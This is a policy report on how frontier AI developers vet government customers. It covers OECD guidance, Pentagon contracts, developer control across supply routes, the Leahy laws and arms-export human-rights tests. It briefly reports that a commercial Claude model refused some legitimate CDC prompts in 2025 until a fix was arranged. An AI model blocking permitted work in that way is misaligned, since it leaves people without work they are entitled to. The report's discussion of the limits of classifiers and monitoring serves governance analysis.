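# Due diligence on government customers before supplying frontier AI

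## What a developer checks before supplying a government agency

In due diligence on a government customer, a supplier investigates a ministry, army, intelligence service or police force, before and during a contract, to find and reduce its risk of contributing to harm. The suppliers here are developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Such checks predate frontier AI. The United States has vetted foreign security units before aiding them since 1997, and sellers of surveillance software and cloud computing have since faced similar questions about the states they serve.

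The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, is the nearest thing to a general standard for AI companies, though it is voluntary. It sets out six steps: a company writes responsible conduct into its policies, identifies possible harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on what it did and helps to repair damage. The steps run at the same time and repeat, so due diligence continues after the customer signs. For customers, the guidance suggests a pre-qualification process and a closer look at any sale that meets high-risk criteria. Its examples of users whose type affects the risk include police and intelligence agencies.

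In one of the guidance's invented cases, Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. Company A, reportedly fined for unlawful union-busting, buys it and uses the results to dismiss suspected organisers. The OECD holds that Company X contributed to the harm, partly through the product's design and partly because the buyer's record made the harm more likely. A university then obtains the same software for a study of productivity and uses it on its own staff without their informed consent. Company X did not contribute to this harm, since neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect misuse. The test is what the seller could have foreseen, and a seller that chose not to check the customer would have a poor defence.

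Checking government customers became a pressing question for AI developers within about a year. The undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) give the sequence. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic announced a deal to supply all three branches of the federal government. On 9 January 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Such a provision lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it, and it was the central issue in the Pentagon contracts of 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes procurement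 rules, then in development, that would go further and require vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A developer that accepts terms like these is relying on the laws that govern the agency and on how the agency usually behaves.

### Three checks that people confuse with it

Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", establish that the buyer is who it claims to be. This is close to trivial for a government department such as the Pentagon. The OECD counts identity checks as one input among several, alongside legal reviews, impact assessments and reports from civil society. When a federal agency buys through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require it to cooperate with reasonable requests for information to verify both who it is and how it uses the model.

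Testing a model shows how it behaves, whoever uses it. Much of what Anthropic told the Pentagon in early 2026 concerned the behavior of its model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said the limits he proposed came from knowledge of the model's failure modes and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise. Unlike an objection to the customer, this kind of objection applies equally to the best-governed army in the world and lapses once the model becomes reliable enough.

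The government's vetting of its suppliers is much more developed than suppliers' vetting of the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months on Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials also authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the federal programme for certifying cloud services, at the highest levels for unclassified data. Those procedures are designed to protect the agency from the company. Buyers have human-rights duties too, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) clarifies how they apply to states and to businesses that buy AI without developing it. An agency that takes those duties seriously is a safer customer, but the supplier still has to check whether it does.

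### Four things to find out

In the remaining checks, the developer looks at how an agency works and who can restrain it, including its oversight, legal constraints, audit capacity and leadership.

To assess oversight, a developer checks who outside the agency can stop it, which is a stricter test than who can inspect it. A court that can halt a programme meets this test, as does a legislature that can cut off funding. An inspector general, the official inside a US agency with statutory power to audit it and report to Congress, can expose misconduct but generally has to rely on others to end it.

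A developer checks what the law allows the agency to do and who can change those limits. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites the Fourth Amendment, three statutes, an executive order on intelligence and a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. All of them constrain the department today, but some are easier to change than others. Amending the Constitution requires ratification by three-quarters of the states. Congress can rewrite a statute, a president can replace an executive order alone, and the department can reissue its own directive. An agency limited mainly by orders and directives can therefore lose those limits without the agreement of anyone outside the executive branch.

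A developer checks audit capacity, meaning whether anyone can reconstruct what was done with the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), written from the military customer's side, lists what a usable record would hold: the model and version, the prompts, the rules that triggered, the human interventions and the outcomes. Even good logs are little use if only the unit under suspicion can read them. Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to wider access, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) offers a partial solution. Every programme that deploys frontier systems would have a register of decisions in which the content of a record could be classified but its existence could not, so an overseer would at least know what to ask for.

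Leaders' willingness to obey limits is the least dependable of the four safeguards, because a new appointee can change it within a week even if no statute changes. A developer can judge it by officials' conduct, such as whether they comply when a court rules against them or how they treat an auditor who brings bad news. The developer still has to check it, because the other three safeguards all assume officials who comply.

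### Why a list of forbidden uses does not settle it

A usage policy is a supplier's published rules on what its product may not be used for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who reach them through cloud providers and resellers. It forbids, among other things, weapons design, predictive policing and tracking people without their consent. The company monitors for breaches and can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user.

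An exception is a contract term that lets a chosen government customer do something the general policy forbids. In June 2024, Anthropic announced a set of exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies" in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Those agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, but the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The general policy now lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contractual limits and safeguards adequate. It seems hard to make that judgement, or to select an agency carefully,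 without examining the agency.

A company that bans dangerous uses instead of vetting its customers treats them all alike and avoids grading governments, but the ban is hard to enforce because the supplier often cannot see the use. In Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, a monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from the customer or the press.

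The law can also change during the contract. If a contract permits "all lawful uses", a new statute or legal memorandum can widen that permission without any change to the text. OpenAI maintains that its agreement ties use to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. But in the language it published, only the weapons directive carries the date of a particular version, and other passages refer simply to "applicable law" and "Department policy", so it is debatable how far the agreement would preserve today's rules if the law changed. Technology can also advance while the law stays the same. Amodei complained that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing statutes did not anticipate.

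Finally, access can pass to another unit. A defence ministry contains many bodies with different missions and overseers, and the one that signs the agreement may not be the end user, the unit that will operate the model. In OpenAI's agreement, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, and supplying them would require a new agreement. Microsoft also restricted access by unit in 2025, when it suspended some services to a single Israeli military unit.

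OpenAI's response to the enforcement problem is to run its own safety stack, the safeguards around a model such as refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. It says this will let it verify independently that the department respects its red lines. Where that works, it is clearly better than a promise alone. But a classifier can assess only the text it is given. If two analysts submitted the same table of phone locations, one with a valid foreign-intelligence purpose and one without, the classifier could not distinguish the two requests, because the difference would be in a case file it never receives.

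### Routes of supply

How much a developer can see or stop depends heavily on how the model reaches the agency.

| Route | What the developer can observe | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Use, through its own monitoring | Single outputs or a whole account |
| Classified cloud with developer staff present | What its classifiers flag and its cleared staff see | Outputs, through the safety stack; the service, by ending the contract |
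| Reseller or integrator | Varies with who hosts the model; sometimes only what the partner reports | The partner's access; the agency's use only indirectly |
| Air-gapped installation | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Future updates and support |
| Handover of weights | Nothing | Nothing already delivered |

On a public cloud, the safeguards work in real time and sometimes block legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

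Contract law can limit the control a developer has through its technology. The Carahsoft terms let Anthropic suspend or terminate an agency's use for a breach, as far as the Contract Disputes Act and other law permit. They also require Anthropic to keep performing until any claim is finally resolved, and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, who works for the government. The terms clearly allow immediate suspension only for a risk to, or an attack on, the service itself. A revised usage policy generally does not bind the agency during a current order unless the agency buys more, so the developer mostly has to rely on the limits it negotiated at the start.

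OpenAI's agreement is the main public example of a classified cloud with developer staff present. In a description published within days of the deal, OpenAI says it runs and updates the classifiers, sends cleared engineers, keeps cleared safety researchers involved and puts no models on edge devices, meaning field hardware such as drones. The description does not cover what cleared staff may tell colleagues who lack clearance, which matters a good deal if those colleagues decide whether to end the contract.

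A reseller handles the sale, while an integrator builds the model into its own product. Scientific American reports that Claude became available in late 2024 on a platform cleared up to "secret" and run by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. By public accounts, that made it the first large language model inside classified systems. The platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work, so the promise Anthropic received came from intermediaries between it and the military. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites press reports that Claude was in use through Palantir's platform during a US military operation in Venezuela in January 2026.

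An air-gapped installation runs on a network cut off from outside systems, which leaves the developer little control over the model. Anthropic had roughly as little control over Claude Gov, even though it was supplied through partner platforms. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a company executive as saying that staff could not log in to modify or disable a model during an operation. Updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider, and the company could not read what military users typed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, since the government claimed it could sabotage operations, but the court later treated its lack of access as undisputed.

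A developer that hands over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, permanently gives up control of the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that people can train the safeguards out of a model once its weights are public. A government that received the weights privately could presumably do the same if it had competent staff.

Militaries have reasons to prefer the lower rows of the table. Wei and Shu argue that a supplier who can change, restrict or withdraw a model holds a kind of power over military decisions for which the state remains legally accountable. They want the state to own the logs, the constraints and the choice of version, and to treat each supplier's model as replaceable. Their argument is conceptual and they report no experiment, but a defence ministry would readily accept it. It conflicts with the OECD's advice that companies look for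 leverage after a sale in the things a system needs to keep running, such as updates, customer support and servers. A military that followed Wei and Shu would design its systems so that losing any one supplier's updates and servers did not matter much. A developer selling to such a customer has to ask most of its questions before delivery, while the agency still wants something from it.

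## Vetting security units under the US Leahy laws, from 1997 to today

Since 1997, two statutes known as the Leahy laws have required the United States government to vet foreign military and police units before aiding them. Both forbid aid to a unit when officials have credible information tying it to a gross violation of human rights. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont sponsored the first versions as conditions on spending bills, and Congress later made both permanent. Evidence of how well the laws have worked now includes audits, a lawsuit and an inspector general's report, public only since October 2026.

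Laws from the 1970s had tried to cut off whole governments with poor human-rights records, according to *Global Human Rights* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service. Under that approach, a president who wants a country's coastguard to help against smugglers has a strong reason to overlook abuses by one of that country's police squads. Barring only the squad disrupts much less cooperation and gives the foreign government a specific problem to fix. A former official who began overseeing the vetting in 2013 wrote in Just Security, an online law journal, that promoting accountability is a less acknowledged purpose of the law. The weakness of judging units is that leaders who order abuse can give the job to a different unit.

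### What the two laws cover

The State Department applies one law to aid under the main foreign-assistance and arms-export statutes. The other law governs the Defense Department's own money. The first appears in the U.S. Code as *Limitation on assistance to security forces*, and the second is in a parallel section on the armed forces. They differ mostly in how an official can bypass the ban.

| | State Department law (22 U.S.C. 2378d) | Defense Department law (10 U.S.C. 362) |
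|---|---|---|
| Way back for a barred unit | The government "is taking effective steps" to bring those responsible to justice | The government "has taken all necessary corrective steps" |
| Emergencies | No exception | Exception for disaster relief and for humanitarian or national security emergencies |
| Waiver | None | In "extraordinary circumstances", after consulting the Secretary of State |
| Notice to Congress | A report when the Secretary finds that effective steps are under way | A report within 15 days of any exception or waiver |
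| Naming barred units in public | Required as far as practicable | Not required |

A foreign government can satisfy the State Department's test while a prosecution is still going on. The Defense Department's test requires the government to have completed its response, though it does not mention prosecution.

Neither law defines a gross violation, so officials use the definition in the U.S. Code's *Human rights and security assistance*. The Congressional Research Service explains that they look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape committed using official authority, though they can assess other acts. Corruption and lesser abuses do not trigger the ban, but the executive branch may refuse aid over them as a matter of policy. A "security force" is any organisation that a state authorises to use force, including to search, detain or arrest, so the term covers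 ordinary police.

"Credible information" is a low standard, meaning roughly information an official could rely on to make a decision. Congress deliberately lowered the standard in 2011 by replacing "evidence" with "information" in the State Department law, and "gross violations" with "a gross violation", so that one incident is enough. Spending bills up to the 2024 fiscal year added that the information need only support a reasonable belief. They also barred officials from rejecting a report solely because its source had criticised US policy.

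The largest gap is sales. The executive branch reads "assistance" as help that American public money pays for. Foreign military sales, which run from government to government, therefore fall outside the laws, and so do direct commercial sales by American companies. Foreign military financing, in which the United States funds the purchase, falls inside. The same rifle can reach the same battalion with or without a Leahy check, depending on who paid for it. (Arms sales face separate export criteria, which mostly look at the country.)

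The Leahy laws also don't cover intelligence funding. Tim Rieser, then an aide to Leahy, acknowledged to the news site Truthout that the law applies only to funds for the State and Defense departments. The CIA could therefore back Afghanistan's Zero Units without Leahy vetting.

### How a case moves through the system

If an American embassy wants to train six officers from a foreign police battalion, the law requires it to submit the battalion for vetting as well as the officers. Otherwise, a unit with a bad record could send the members with the cleanest records.

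Embassy staff run consular, political, security and human-rights checks and judge whether anything damaging they find is credible. The case goes into a database called INVEST (International Vetting and Security Tracking), which the State Department has used since 2010. In most cases, officials in Washington then review it again, a step that the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor has traditionally overseen. The State Department must routinely ask the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies for information, and must make it easy for outside groups to send in reports. If a report describes an abuse without naming the unit responsible, officials must try to identify the unit.

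In ordinary vetting, a single objection can halt the aid, according to Israel National News. When the Defense Department funds the aid, the Secretary of Defense applies the department's own Leahy law but must first consider the State Department's records.

A barred unit can become eligible for aid again through remediation, on which the State and Defense Departments issued a joint policy in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Under the State Department law, the Secretary of State must determine that the foreign government is taking effective steps against those responsible and report this to Congress. When aid is withheld from a unit because of the ban, the State Department must also help the foreign government bring those responsible to justice, as far as practicable.

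This procedure does not work when nobody knows which unit will get the aid. For example, the United States may send ammunition to a defence ministry that decides months later where it goes. Congress addressed such cases in 2022. The State Department must regularly give the recipient government a list of barred units, and since the end of that year the government has had to promise in writing to keep the aid from them. Many governments have signed such agreements. The requirement affects Egypt, Israel and Ukraine, among others. The quality of the list matters a great deal because the recipient decides which units get the aid, and it can supply a unit missing from the list without breaking its promise.

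### Volumes, costs and audits

The State Department vetted some 160,000 individuals and units in the 2012 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Leahy Law" Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance*, which credits the database with a major increase in vetting. Charles Blaha, who later ran the office in charge of vetting, writes in *Except for Israel* (2025) that the department vetted over 200,000 requests a year during his time there, and that it barred thousands of units, including some in Turkey, a NATO ally.

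If he means thousands each year, the department refused somewhere between one and five per cent of requests. The estimate is rough because requests cover individuals as well as units. A low rate is hard to interpret. Embassies may have learned not to put forward units that would fail, in which case much of the law's effect comes before vetting starts, or the checks may miss many that should be refused.

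Vetting is cheap. Congress directed $20 million to human-rights vetting for the 2024 fiscal year, or about $100 a request using Blaha's figure for volume, although that probably leaves out much of the embassies' own time. According to a defence of the laws printed in the Congressional Record (2014), vetting received too little money, less than 0.02 per cent of the cost of US military assistance.

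The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Human Rights* (2013) that more guidance, monitoring and training could improve how officials applied the laws. GAO and the two departments' inspectors general later reported lapses with particular kinds of aid, including aid whose final recipient is unknown when it is transferred.

A GAO report of April 2025 examined a related process, the State Department's response when American weapons harm civilians. Eleven senators cited it in a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2025), saying that the department had received hundreds of reports and completed no investigations. They pointed out that a Leahy case should be easier to decide, because it does not matter whose weapons the unit used.

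### The separate procedure for Israel

A separate body, the Israel Leahy Vetting Forum, vets Israeli units. In the ordinary process, one objection can stop aid to a unit. In the forum, a working group that includes the US embassy in Jerusalem and the State Department's Near East bureau has to agree to withhold aid, and the United States consults the Israeli government before anyone recommends doing so. An Israeli unit therefore stays eligible when officials disagree.

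Blaha, the most persistent critic, worked in the office that applied the law. He argues that only Israel gets this treatment, despite years of credible reports of abuses by its forces. In December 2024, a group of Palestinians and Palestinian Americans sued the State Department to make it apply the law to Israel. Blaha told Fortune (2024) that enforcing the law would have prevented much of the harm to civilians in Gaza.

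The US government has responded that it does review Israeli conduct. John Kirby, a White House spokesman under President Biden, insisted that officials took the matter seriously, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. He said the State Department had examined past incidents and had yet to find that any violated international humanitarian law. This only partly answers the complaint, because the Leahy laws set a different test and critics object to how the reviews work as much as to their results.

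The department's better reply is that it has applied the law and found that the violations had been remedied. In 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, determined that four Israeli units had committed gross violations but that Israel had taken sufficient corrective action, so all four stayed eligible. Blaha replied in Just Security that the cases were years old, that none came from Gaza, and that Blinken had merely ratified what Israel had already decided. He also argued that in two of the cases the corrective action fell short of what the department demands from other countries.

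The department separately cleared Netzah Yehuda, an Israeli battalion whose soldiers had detained a man named Omar Assad shortly before he died of a stress-induced heart attack. The department had earlier said it expected a thorough criminal investigation. Just Security's *The State Department's Wrong Decision to Exempt IDF Unit from Leahy Law Ineligibility* objects that no member of the battalion was ever charged over the death. If so, it is hard to see what "effective steps" the department could have found to bring anyone to justice in Assad's case.

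The department's inspector general then examined how it handles aid that it cannot trace to a unit. The report, finished in September 2025, was classified, but the Washington Post described its main findings a month later in an article that Reader Supported News republished as *Classified US Report Finds Backlog of Hundreds of Possible Israeli Human Rights Violations*. The inspector general found that Israeli units had committed "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza and that reviewing them would take the department "multiple years". The inspector general also confirmed that the forum involves more senior officials and takes longer than other reviews. The legal publication Lawfare later obtained the report, and McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers to Israel*, put the backlog at more than 12 years.

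Blaha (2026), in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception" to the Leahy Law*, treats the findings as proof that the department is breaking the law. The evidence that Israel gets a different and slower process is now very strong. It is less clear whether the process is unlawful, because the statute sets no deadline for reviewing a report and does not specify who must agree. The ban applies once the Secretary "has credible information", so a department that treats a report as credible only after a full review can delay the ban by delaying the review. The list of barred units then stays empty, and Israel's written promise to respect it has no effect. Critics would answer that Congress chose a low standard of evidence so that a well-documented report would be enough.

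### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The permanent law has changed little, but the organisation that applies it has changed a great deal. The official text of the State Department law, as certified in November 2025, shows no amendment after March 2022.

A 2025 reorganisation plan split the office that ran the vetting between a new Office of Sanctions and Reports and a compliance office under a different undersecretary. Just Security reported estimates that the human-rights bureau as a whole could lose 80% of its staff. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025), the State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers on 11 July 2025, and nearly 3,000 people were due to leave once other departures were included. These totals cover the whole department and do not show how many vetting staff lost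 their jobs. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, senators had complained that the department had not explained how it would keep the bureau's expertise, including in Leahy vetting.

The department also closed the Human Rights Reporting Gateway, a website it had opened in 2022 where anyone could report abuses by foreign forces. DAWN's *United States* (2025), a statement from an advocacy group that works on the Middle East, said in August that the site had been removed without explanation. Rieser, who wrote the 2011 amendment on gathering such information, told the BBC in a report carried by K24 Digital that the department was "clearly ignoring the law". The statute requires procedures that "facilitate receipt" of outside information but does not mention a website, so the department could comply through embassies or email if either worked about as well as the site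 did.

Embassies may be a weak point in vetting. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that an aide to the US ambassador in Jerusalem had repeatedly suppressed or rewritten staff reports on Israeli activities; CLG News' *U.S. Diplomat Suppressed and Altered Reports Critical of Israel* (2026) reproduces the opening of the article. The suppressed memo it describes concerned West Bank settlements, and the excerpt does not mention vetting. But vetting starts with what embassy staff write down, and the embassy in Jerusalem also belongs to the forum that must agree before Israel loses aid.

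### What a private supplier could copy

An AI developer could copy the focus on units fairly easily by naming the end user in the contract and checking that body's record as well as the ministry's. For a ministry-wide licence, it could follow the 2022 amendment by attaching a list of barred units that the ministry promises in writing not to supply. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does this crudely by leaving out the department's intelligence agencies. The low standard of evidence also suits a company, because refusing a sale punishes nobody and so doesn't require the proof a criminal court would.

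Remediation is worth copying because it gives a refused customer a reason to improve. The developer should write down the conditions before it first refuses a customer, and someone other than the customer should confirm that they have been met. Blinken's four determinations show how the test weakens if the supplier adopts the customer's account of its own disciplinary action. A developer also needs to decide in advance how to resolve disagreements among its reviewers. If the company needs the sales team's consent to refuse a customer, its process will have the same flaw as the Israel forum.

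A similar check on AI customers would need a longer list of violations. A unit that reads a whole population's messages could pass a Leahy check if it doesn't torture or kill anyone, yet a language model would be more useful to that unit than to most units that torture people.

A company cannot draw on the government's sources. It has no embassies to interview witnesses and no right to ask the CIA for information, so it depends on court records, journalists, human-rights groups and the customer's own answers. It could start with the State Department's published list of barred units, but that list covers only foreign forces, not the American agencies that dominate the AI contracts of 2026, and it may leave out units that the Secretary keeps secret on national security grounds.

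A company also lacks the government's authority. The State Department withholds public money under an act of Congress, and a foreign army that wants the aid has to deal with the US government. A developer that turns down a unit gives up its own revenue, and a competitor may quickly take the contract. The developer's one clear advantage is that it has far fewer government customers to vet than the State Department's 200,000 requests a year, so it can afford to spend much more than $100 on each.

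## Human-rights tests for arms exports, from 2008 to today

The Leahy laws apply only to units that receive American aid. When a foreign government buys weapons, officials in the exporting state have to predict what the buyer will do with them, and they refuse a licence if the risk of abuse is too high. The main tests differ in the level of risk that requires refusal.

### The thresholds

Each EU member state licenses its own arms exports, but since December 2008 all have had to apply the same eight criteria, set out in Common Position 2008/944. The second criterion covers human rights and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its current wording comes from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025). A state must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the equipment "might be used to commit or facilitate" internal repression or serious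 violations of humanitarian law. Internal repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention.

The Council of the EU's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), written for licensing officials, says that showing a clear risk that equipment *might* be used for repression requires less evidence than showing a clear risk that it *will* be. An official has to show that the danger is real, but not that abuse is probable.

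States must also refuse exports that would break an embargo or treaty (criterion one), provoke or prolong a conflict inside the buyer's country (three) or carry a clear risk of aggression against another country (four). States only have to consider the remaining criteria, which cover the security of the exporter and its allies (five), the buyer's record on terrorism and international law (six), the risk that someone diverts or re-exports the goods (seven) and the effect on the buyer's development (eight).

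The 2025 revision kept the "clear risk" threshold but widened the list of abuses. The Council of the EU's *EU Common Position on Arms Export Controls* originally referred to equipment that might be "used for internal repression". The new text adds serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children, and also covers equipment that only facilitates repression. This last change probably matters most for equipment such as surveillance systems, which help find victims without physically harming them. The next review is due by April 2030.

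Member states still reach different decisions under the common text, and the guide leaves them "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations". Before the revision, the peace-building charity Saferworld complained in *Reviewing EU Common Position* that some states had delivered equipment into the war in Yemen and some had supplied buyers who apparently passed weapons to armed groups in Syria and Iraq, while other states refused to do either.

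The Arms Trade Treaty has been in force since 24 December 2014 and has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* record. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) describes how the treaty works in two stages. Article 6 bans some transfers outright, including any where the exporter knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If no ban applies, article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations, and whether any measures could reduce that risk. The exporter must refuse the transfer if the risk is still "overriding".

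The treaty doesn't define "overriding". The word suggests that the risk must outweigh something, which lets an exporter weigh the expected benefits to peace and security against the risk. By 2024, the treaty's working group on the two articles had spent several years on a voluntary guide to their key concepts (Arms Trade Treaty, 2024).

In the United States, the threshold has changed with the president. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2023) barred a transfer if officials judged it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for atrocities or other serious violations. Officials also had to consider whether the recipient's security institutions were subject to the rule of law, with effective accountability and civilian control. No other test described here addresses the governance of the buyer's forces as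 directly in the policy itself.

President Trump rescinded that policy in March 2025. The White House gave no explanation or replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Rescinds Biden’s Arms Transfers Policy* (2025). On 9 April he reinstated the policy from his first term, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy* (2025) reported. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum Regarding U.S. Conventional Arms Transfer Policy*, officials must refuse a transfer only if they have "actual knowledge" that the recipient will use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. They must still consider the risk of lesser abuses, but no level of risk short of knowledge obliges them to refuse. The policy also dropped recipients' past behaviour as an explicit factor, although past behaviour helps predict future behaviour.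 Axios' *With eye on exports boost, Trump admin revises arms transfer policies* (2018) identified this omission as the biggest change.

| Test | The exporter must refuse if | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, criterion two | There is a "clear risk" that the goods "might be used" for repression or serious violations | In force, revised April 2025 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, article 6 | It knows the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes | In force since 2014 |
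| Arms Trade Treaty, article 7 | The risk of serious violations is "overriding" | In force since 2014 |
| US policy of 2023 | Serious violations are "more likely than not" | Rescinded March 2025 |
| US policy of 2018 | It has "actual knowledge" that atrocities will follow | In force again since April 2025 |

Suppose officials see a 30 per cent chance that a police force will use armoured vehicles to kill protesters. An EU state should refuse the sale, since 30 per cent is surely a clear risk. The 2023 American policy would have allowed the sale at 30 per cent and barred it at 60. The 2018 policy allows it at either figure, because a 60 per cent chance isn't knowledge. Under article 7 of the treaty, the answer depends on what the exporter weighs against the risk. None of the texts gives percentages, and in practice officials would probably argue more about the estimate than about the threshold.

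The wording of the 2023 policy may also matter less than it seems. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Policy Void* that the policy fell far short in practice, above all over support for Israel's campaigns in Gaza and Lebanon. It acknowledged that the policy may have done more in routine cases that drew less political attention.

### What officials ask about the buyer

The EU guide lists several dozen questions for assessing a recipient under criterion two. Many of them address the four things an AI developer needs to find out about an agency.

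| Object of assessment | Questions from the EU guide, condensed |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Are the courts independent and able to prosecute serious violations? Has the state accepted outside investigations and acted on the findings? |
| Legal constraints | Does national law punish violations of humanitarian law? Do military manuals and rules of engagement include it? Do the forces have trained legal advisers? |
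| Audit capacity | Does the end user secure and manage its stockpiles? Will it accept verification? Are theft and leakage known problems? |
| Leadership | Must commanders prevent and punish abuse? Has the state failed to investigate or prosecute past violations? Could a sudden change of government alter its willingness to obey the law? |

To assess discipline, officials also ask whether officers and ordinary soldiers learn humanitarian law, including during exercises. The guide puts a lot of weight on what happens after an abuse. An isolated violation is not necessarily grounds for refusal, but a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause "serious concern". A long gap since the last publicised repression does not prove that the risk has gone, because the army may have had no protests to suppress.

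The audit questions are the least useful for AI. They establish whether an army knows where its rifles are, but not whether anyone could later work out who fired them and on whose orders. An AI developer would need the equivalent record of who used its system and on whose orders.

The questions on diversion are easier to apply to frontier AI. Officials ask whether the goods would suit another branch of the security forces better than the stated buyer, and whether the branches buy through separate channels. They also ask whether they would grant the licence if that other branch were the buyer. A developer considering a sale to an army's logistics command could likewise ask whether it would supply the domestic intelligence service. If not, it needs a good reason to believe that the model will stay with the logistics command.

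Officials using the guide gather answers from embassies, UN bodies, journalists and local human-rights groups, and then "reach a judgement". The guide has no scoring system, so two states could answer every question the same way and still decide differently.

### Checks after delivery

End-use monitoring means checking after delivery that the agreed body holds the product and uses it for the agreed purpose. EU states do most of their checking beforehand. They may grant a licence only with "reliable prior knowledge of end use", which usually means an end-user certificate in which the buyer identifies itself, the goods and their destination. The buyer may also promise to respect humanitarian law and consent to on-site inspection, but both are optional. Even with that consent, the exporter can inspect only if the importing state agrees.

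The United States runs two larger programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales by American companies. Embassy staff check that the buyer is genuine before a licence is issued, and check after shipment that the goods reached the buyer. They complete a few hundred checks a year, concentrating on suspicious cases, out of tens of thousands of licence applications. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers government-to-government sales. For most equipment, staff make routine observations, often while visiting for other reasons. Sensitive items such as portable anti-aircraft missiles get "enhanced" monitoring, in which staff count them by serial number, typically once a year, and inspect the storage sites.

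In January 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in specially monitored equipment sent to Ukraine, although inventories are hard to carry out in a war zone.

More seriously, neither programme routinely examines how the buyer uses the equipment. In 2018, Guatemalan forces used American-donated jeeps in a show of force outside a UN-backed anti-corruption commission. An inventory would have found every jeep present and in working order. GAO reviewed monitoring in Central America in 2022 and found that the Defense Department had not established whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only as intended.

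The latest American order is unlikely to fix this. The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (February 2026) gave the department 90 days to write new criteria for enhanced monitoring and created a group to coordinate the checks. The Arms Control Association's *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* judged that the group's main task was to prevent diversion, not to find out whether buyers commit abuses. Most of the order is about using arms sales to expand American factories. Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order puts commercial aims above strategic ones while leaving the 2018 policy in force.

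### F-35 parts for Israel

The British litigation over F-35 fighter jets helps show how much weight an export test carries against an ally's needs, because ministers conceded that the risk existed. The High Court set out the events in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). Britain's export criteria use the EU's test of a "clear risk" that items "might be used" for serious violations. In August 2024 the Foreign Secretary advised that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza, and that military equipment used there met this test. On 2 September the Business Secretary, who is responsible for licences, suspended those for items that might be used in the conflict. About 30 licences were suspended, according to Eichner's *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* (2026).

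The British government exempted most F-35 parts from its restrictions on arms exports to Israel. Britain is the second-largest supplier to the F-35 programme after the United States and the only source of many critical components. Israel buys the aircraft and can draw on a pool of spare parts that serves the international fleet. The Defence Secretary had advised that Britain could not stop licensing parts for Israel without disrupting the entire programme, which would have a "profound" effect on international peace and security and on American confidence in Britain. The government therefore blocked only the parts it could identify as destined for Israel.

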